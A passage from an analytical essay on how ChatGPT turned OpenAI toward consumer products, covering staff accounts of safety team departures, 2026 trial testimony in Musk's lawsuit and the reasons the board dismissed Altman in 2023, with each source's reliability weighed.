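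The speed of the 2023 releases is also weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI had already developed some of the technology behind them. It had GPT-4 when it launched ChatGPT and presented it in March as a model that could take in pictures, so the September release gave subscribers an existing ability. The iPhone app used Whisper, a speech-recognition program that OpenAI had already made public. Most of the visible new effort in 2023 went into turning the technology into products for ordinary users, which OpenAI had not prepared to do.

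The revenue forecasts can support either side. They appear to be the ones OpenAI was presenting to investors when Reuters reported them in December 2022, within a month of ChatGPT's release. Financial plans usually take longer than that to draw up, so OpenAI was probably expecting steep growth before it knew about the chatbot's success. However, Kahn wrote in January that the company was counting on ChatGPT to lure customers. OpenAI might also have grown from $30 million to $200 million without a consumer business, by adding API customers and selling its models through Microsoft. The forecasts are therefore evidence of commercial ambition, but little evidence of whom OpenAI intended to sell to. OpenAI apparently beat them fivefold, which is better evidence of ChatGPT's influence because it means something happened in 2023 that the plan had not allowed for.

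The executives describe the consumer business as an accident. Altman told Stratechery that when OpenAI made its first deal with Microsoft in 2019, "no one thought we were going to be one of the giant consumer companies". He said he had wanted to run a research laboratory and had not thought he "was signing up to have to run a big consumer Internet company". His priorities have since changed. When asked which would be worth more in five years, he chose a site with a billion daily users over the most advanced model.

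Fidji Simo wrote in *Joining OpenAI at 10* (December 2025) that "there was never a plan to build a consumer or enterprise business". She was describing how OpenAI got started, though people sometimes take the statement to be about 2022. She had joined only four months before, to run OpenAI's products, so her account of its early history is secondhand. It agrees with everything else on record about 2015, but it would be wrong about 2022, because by then OpenAI had an API business, an image generator used by the public and a chatbot in preparation.

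Both executives also have reasons to prefer the account in which the success was an accident. Critics, including Musk, accuse OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose for money, and the company's fortune is easier to defend if nobody planned it. Still, Altman's account is believable on the narrower point that OpenAI didn't expect success on this scale. OpenAI had no subscription, no phone app and too few servers when ChatGPT appeared, and in January 2023 Brockman was still happy to leave the selling to Microsoft.

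OpenAI was already a business before ChatGPT and might have offered the public a chatbot without it, but ChatGPT changed which customers the company served first. Within two months OpenAI was charging individuals directly, and within a year it was giving them new models and features before most developers. When Altman spoke at Sequoia in 2025, an audience member said that most of OpenAI's revenue came from consumer subscriptions, and Altman did not dispute it.

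### The business by late 2026

The consumer business has kept growing. OpenAI reported more than 200 million weekly users in August 2024 (Willison, 2024, *OpenAI says ChatGPT usage has doubled since last year*). In October 2025 Altman announced more than 800 million, eight times the figure of two years earlier (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*). Over the same two years, OpenAI's count of developers only doubled, to 4 million. That December, Simo repeated the 800 million figure and also reported a million business customers. All of these figures come from the company. The paying audience has spread beyond people who can afford $20 a month. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* (2026) described a low-cost subscription, first sold in India in August 2025, as its fastest-growing plan. On 8 June 2026 OpenAI said it had confidentially filed to sell shares to the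 public, though it had not settled on a date and "it may be a while". CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* gave the company's valuation as $852 billion, about 29 times the $29 billion that Kahn had reported in January 2023.

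## What staff, reporters and court witnesses say about the company's culture

When Josh Achiam joined OpenAI in 2017, it had about 50 people. He testified in 2026 that the company had felt like "an extension of a graduate student lab in a university", according to Field and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. Another safety researcher, Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

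Some insiders trace the change in OpenAI's culture to ChatGPT. They told reporters this in confidence or said it publicly after leaving. Others described the company under oath when Musk's lawsuit came to trial. All of them had to account for the nonprofit board's dismissal of Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023 and his return five days later.

### What insiders told reporters

Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel published *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* in The Atlantic two days after the dismissal. Their ten sources, some of whom still worked at the company, could talk freely because they were anonymous. But this also means readers can't tell which side of the company's arguments each source was on, and both sides had a motive to talk that weekend.

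Some of the claims are specific. OpenAI already had few trust-and-safety staff to deal with abuse of its products, and after ChatGPT became popular it moved some of them from other kinds of abuse to fraud. Some employees struggled with their mental health under the strain. Communication was so poor that people learned a colleague had been fired when the name disappeared from Slack.

Some safety staff outside the project missed ChatGPT's launch, but this is weaker evidence of carelessness than it sounds, because OpenAI was deliberately playing the launch down. It had told employees not to present the release as a product launch, according to a 2025 report in The Atlantic quoted in Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*. The overstretched abuse team is better evidence that ChatGPT changed working life, because the team's extra work came from an audience that nobody had planned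 for.

Fortune (2024) reported that many of the people who joined OpenAI after ChatGPT's launch came from product, sales and marketing, whereas earlier recruits had come from AI research or safety. It described the result as a possible clash of cultures. Fortune gave no breakdown by department, but its description suggests that much of OpenAI's hiring in 2023 was for commercial roles.

Hao told Tech Policy Press that some people had joined OpenAI because they liked building products, and others because they trusted the nonprofit to stop commercialisation if it became dangerous. In her account, ChatGPT convinced both groups that they had been right. The product builders saw how much the technology could earn. The more cautious staff saw 100 million people using it in unexpected and sometimes abusive ways, and wanted to slow down. Altman and Brockman encouraged the commercial momentum, while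 Sutskever increasingly shared the fears of the cautious group.

This account is believable, but the split was older than ChatGPT. The safety specialists who founded Anthropic had left by 2021. The two camps' work also overlapped. Safety researchers had invented the training method behind ChatGPT, and Leike, who later complained about the company's focus on products, had worked on the chatbot.

Leike's alignment team, which worked on making models behave as intended, seems to have objected more to the GPT-4 rollout that followed, despite six months of safety work. Hao and Warzel reported that many of its members were uncomfortable with how quickly OpenAI released GPT-4 and built it into other products, and thought their own safety work on it was insufficient.

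Hao later interviewed about 260 people for her book *Empire of AI* (2025), but OpenAI declined to cooperate. The number of interviews makes it less likely that a few aggrieved sources shaped the story, though the book has less of the company's side of disputed events. According to Hao, Sutskever objected to Altman on personal as well as strategic grounds, because he did not think Altman was the right person to control artificial general intelligence (AGI).

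Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left in 2025, was friendlier to OpenAI but also described a company in a hurry. He compared it to the early years of Facebook and noted how many colleagues had come from Meta, according to Dataconomy. He helped build Codex, a programming tool, in seven weeks with a team of about 17, including four researchers and two people in sales and marketing. He was describing OpenAI well after ChatGPT's first year, so his account is better evidence of its later culture than of when the change happened.

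### Resignations and OpenAI's replies

Leike gave his reasons for resigning on X, formerly Twitter, in May 2024. He wrote under his own name about work he had run, which makes him a stronger source than an anonymous employee. However, people explaining a resignation seldom describe their former employer favorably.

He had led the Superalignment team with Sutskever, who left the same week. OpenAI set up the team in July 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's launch, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team was looking for a successor to RLHF. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member, explained in an interview that human raters would be unable to judge the answers of a system much more capable than themselves, according to the blogger Zvi's summary in *OpenAI #8*.

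So OpenAI was still willing to make large commitments to safety research after ChatGPT succeeded, but it does not seem to have kept this one. Aschenbrenner said that the company changed its priorities after November 2023 and broke its promise of computing power, which had been important in recruiting people to the team. He had a grievance, since OpenAI had dismissed him in April 2024, but Fortune also reported that the team had not received what the company promised.

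Altman's 2026 testimony suggests a possible reason. After ChatGPT, he said, "it became clear to us we would need a lot more compute", both for research and for the models the public was using (Lopatto and Field, 2026). Chatbot users take up processing time that researchers might want. Nobody has shown that ChatGPT's users took Superalignment's share, but a popular free product made any promise of a fixed percentage of compute harder to keep.

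OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after its two leaders had left. By that August, nearly half of the staff who worked on the long-term risks of AGI had left, a former researcher told Fortune (2024). Later that year, OpenAI dissolved its AGI Readiness team. Rosie Campbell, a member of that team, testified that the company became less focused on research and more focused on commercial products during her time there. She could have looked for another job at OpenAI but saw no opening for the work she wanted to do, Piedmont Exedra reported.

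Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI board's safety committee, testified that about 200 people at the company worked on safety and that other teams had taken over some of the dissolved teams' research. The Verge's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle over OpenAI* lists the groups he described, which include teams for guardrails, evaluations, alignment and the rules that models should follow. With that many people working on safety, it's hard to argue that OpenAI gave up on it. But Leike's actual complaint could still be right, because much of this work makes current products safer to sell. A company can employ more people for that while spending less on problems that may be ten years away.

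Before OpenAI released GPT-4 Omni in May 2024, some safety staff felt pressure to rush a new test for catastrophic risks to meet the launch date, three people told reporters in an article carried by the Sun Journal. By their account, OpenAI invited employees to a party for the model before the testing began, when it could not yet know whether the model would pass. The three spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation, and the pressure they described does not prove that the tests missed anything.

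Altman immediately replied to Leike, agreeing that the company had "a lot more to do". His broader defence is iterative deployment. In a 2023 interview with The Atlantic, quoted by The Servitor, he said that OpenAI could have kept building in private for five more years and produced "something jaw-dropping", but the public would have had no time to prepare for the shock. On this view, ChatGPT was a safety measure because it warned people about what was coming.

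In March 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had held back GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019 over fears of misuse, and presented such caution as part of an older way of thinking about AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, accused it of rewriting history. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages, first a partial version and then the whole model months later, and Brundage considered that iterative deployment already. His example weakens the idea that a company must choose between releasing early and releasing cautiously.

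The defence also leaves much of Leike's complaint unanswered. Iterative deployment is a reason to release a system to the public before it is perfect, but it does not settle how much testing each release should have or how much computing power should go to research that no current product needs.

More former employees might have spoken publicly if OpenAI had not discouraged them. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) reported that departing staff had to sign agreements not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. While those terms were in place, the lack of public complaints was poor evidence that people had left happy. Altman later apologised for the terms, and OpenAI dropped them.

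### What witnesses said in court

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued, accusing Altman and Brockman of abandoning the charity's mission in order to enrich themselves. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. Musk wanted the court to reverse OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit business, remove both men from their posts and award tens of billions of dollars, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

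Unlike anonymous sources, court witnesses can go to prison for lying under oath, and opposing lawyers can challenge what they say. But lawyers choose the questions, and several former insiders appeared only in excerpts from recorded interviews. Much of the testimony about culture came from Musk's side of the case, and he owns a competing AI company, xAI.

Helen Toner, a director from 2021 to 2023, testified that she learned of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised. "I was used to the board not being very informed about things," she said, and this made her think that Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee the company (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). She had told much the same story on a podcast in May 2024 (Fortune, 2024). The Atlantic's 2023 article also mentioned a director who found out on Twitter, but that may have been Toner, so it may not be independent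 support.

Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, described a stronger reaction. She testified that the entire board had "voiced extreme concern" about the launch happening "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. This was the first concern about Altman that she raised internally. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, and Robertson and colleagues noted that her answers in court often differed slightly from those in her earlier deposition. Her claim about how strongly the board felt therefore deserves some caution, but there is better support for the claim that Altman did not tell the directors.

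*Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that Tasha McCauley, who joined the board in 2018, also said Altman had not informed directors of the decision to launch. She saw this as part of a wider problem, and testified that other people at the company had copied Altman's dishonesty, producing "a culture of lying and a culture of deceit" (Field and Lopatto, 2026). Her accusation covers the whole company, but she oversaw it part-time and said she was relying partly on what senior staff told the board.

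In the testimony that Lopatto and Field reported, Altman did not explain the ChatGPT omission. He spoke generally of a breakdown in trust and a big difference of opinion, and said he felt bad about "the misunderstandings" with the board.

Altman probably did not consult the board about ChatGPT because it seemed unimportant and the decision came quickly, and because he was not in the habit of keeping directors informed. He could reasonably have said that OpenAI expected little of the release and that a chief executive does not consult the board about every demo. But by his own account most staff had opposed this one, and he evidently thought some minor releases were worth raising with directors. Willison records that two months earlier Altman had emailed the board about releasing a much smaller model, arguing that such releases make it "harder for new efforts to get funded".

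On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The legal limit was three years, according to Fortune (2026). Michigan Public (2026) reported that the verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the case, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it. DW reported that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

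The verdict therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, jurors also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped it do so or whether Musk's attempts to hire OpenAI's staff should count against him. They did not have to decide whether Toner, McCauley or Altman was telling the truth about the board.

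The jury's finding implies that by 2021, three years before he filed his 2024 lawsuit and before ChatGPT existed, Musk knew or should have known about the conduct he was complaining of. The jury did not find that this conduct was wrong, but its decision fits poorly with the idea that OpenAI's commercial ambitions began with ChatGPT.

### Why the board dismissed Altman

When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, it said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI declined to say what he had concealed. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain themselves or resign, and said the management team would otherwise leave. Nearly all employees then signed a letter threatening to quit unless Altman returned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal and now regretted it, also signed.

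The Atlantic presented the crisis as the end of a year of tension that began with ChatGPT, but Hao did not claim to know the board's reasons. When Tech Policy Press asked her days later whether they were still unknown, she answered, "We have no idea, absolutely no idea." Many readers, however, took the Atlantic's account to mean that cautious directors had removed a chief executive who was moving too fast.

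The directors later gave reasons that mostly concerned honesty. In her 2024 podcast interview, Toner denied that a technical advance had frightened the board and said that Altman had withheld information for years. The court heard about several examples:

- He had not been fully open about his interest in OpenAI's startup fund, which Field and Lopatto described as the main reason for the dismissal. Altman testified that he never received money from the fund.
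- He had told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner off the board, which McCauley denied having said. The dispute followed a paper by Toner that implied some criticism of OpenAI's safety policy.
- He had not told the board about ChatGPT's launch.

Mira Murati's complaints were about Altman's management. She testified that he told people what they wanted to hear, set executives against one another and put off controversial decisions, and that these problems continued after his return. She had still wanted him back, and said that the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board had not followed a process anyone could trust. Toner acknowledged that the directors had neither heard Altman's side nor consulted Microsoft. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called their handling of the firing "amateur city", according to Lopatto (2026).

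The best evidence that the board did not fire Altman over the speed of development is a review by the law firm WilmerHale. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or the pace of development. It attributed the firing to a loss of trust and concluded that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents, far more than any reporter could. However, it was working for a committee of the new board, not the board that fired Altman, and OpenAI published only a short summary. Zilis complained in court that the firm had not told the public what really happened.

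Distrust of Altman and concern about safety are hard to separate. McCauley testified that Altman had misrepresented what OpenAI's lawyers said about GPT-4 Turbo, and Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released the model without a safety review. Whether or not that is true, directors who rely on a chief executive to tell them which safety checks were done cannot do their job if they stop believing him. Sutskever testified that Altman's lying and habit of setting executives against each other destroyed trust and made it harder to create safe AGI.

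Even Altman has credited the old board with a safety motive. In a later interview quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI #10*, he said its members had been "genuine in their level of conviction and concern about AGI going wrong", though he disagreed with everything they concluded from it. In court, however, he called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal", Quartz (2026) reported.

The two explanations are therefore largely compatible. The directors seem to have fired Altman because they no longer believed him, and his reliability mattered more after ChatGPT because millions of people were using OpenAI's technology and the company was under more pressure to release more. The evidence does not support the claim that the board fired him to stop commercialisation. The startup fund and the quarrels among executives could have led the board to distrust him even without ChatGPT's success.

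ChatGPT's contribution is harder to judge. Sutskever testified that he had been considering his concerns for about a year before the dismissal, since roughly the time of the launch, but Toner spoke of a problem lasting years. The staff letter doesn't settle the matter either, because people who wanted more caution could still sign it to save the company, as Campbell's testimony suggests. She thought Altman's return was the best way to keep OpenAI from disintegrating, although she worried that the new directors had less experience with safety than the old ones.

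The failed dismissal probably strengthened the commercial side more than the launch alone had. Toner and McCauley left the board, and Sutskever left the company six months later. In March 2024 the new board gave Altman a seat and added three other directors, including Fidji Simo, who was then running Instacart and later became OpenAI's head of products.
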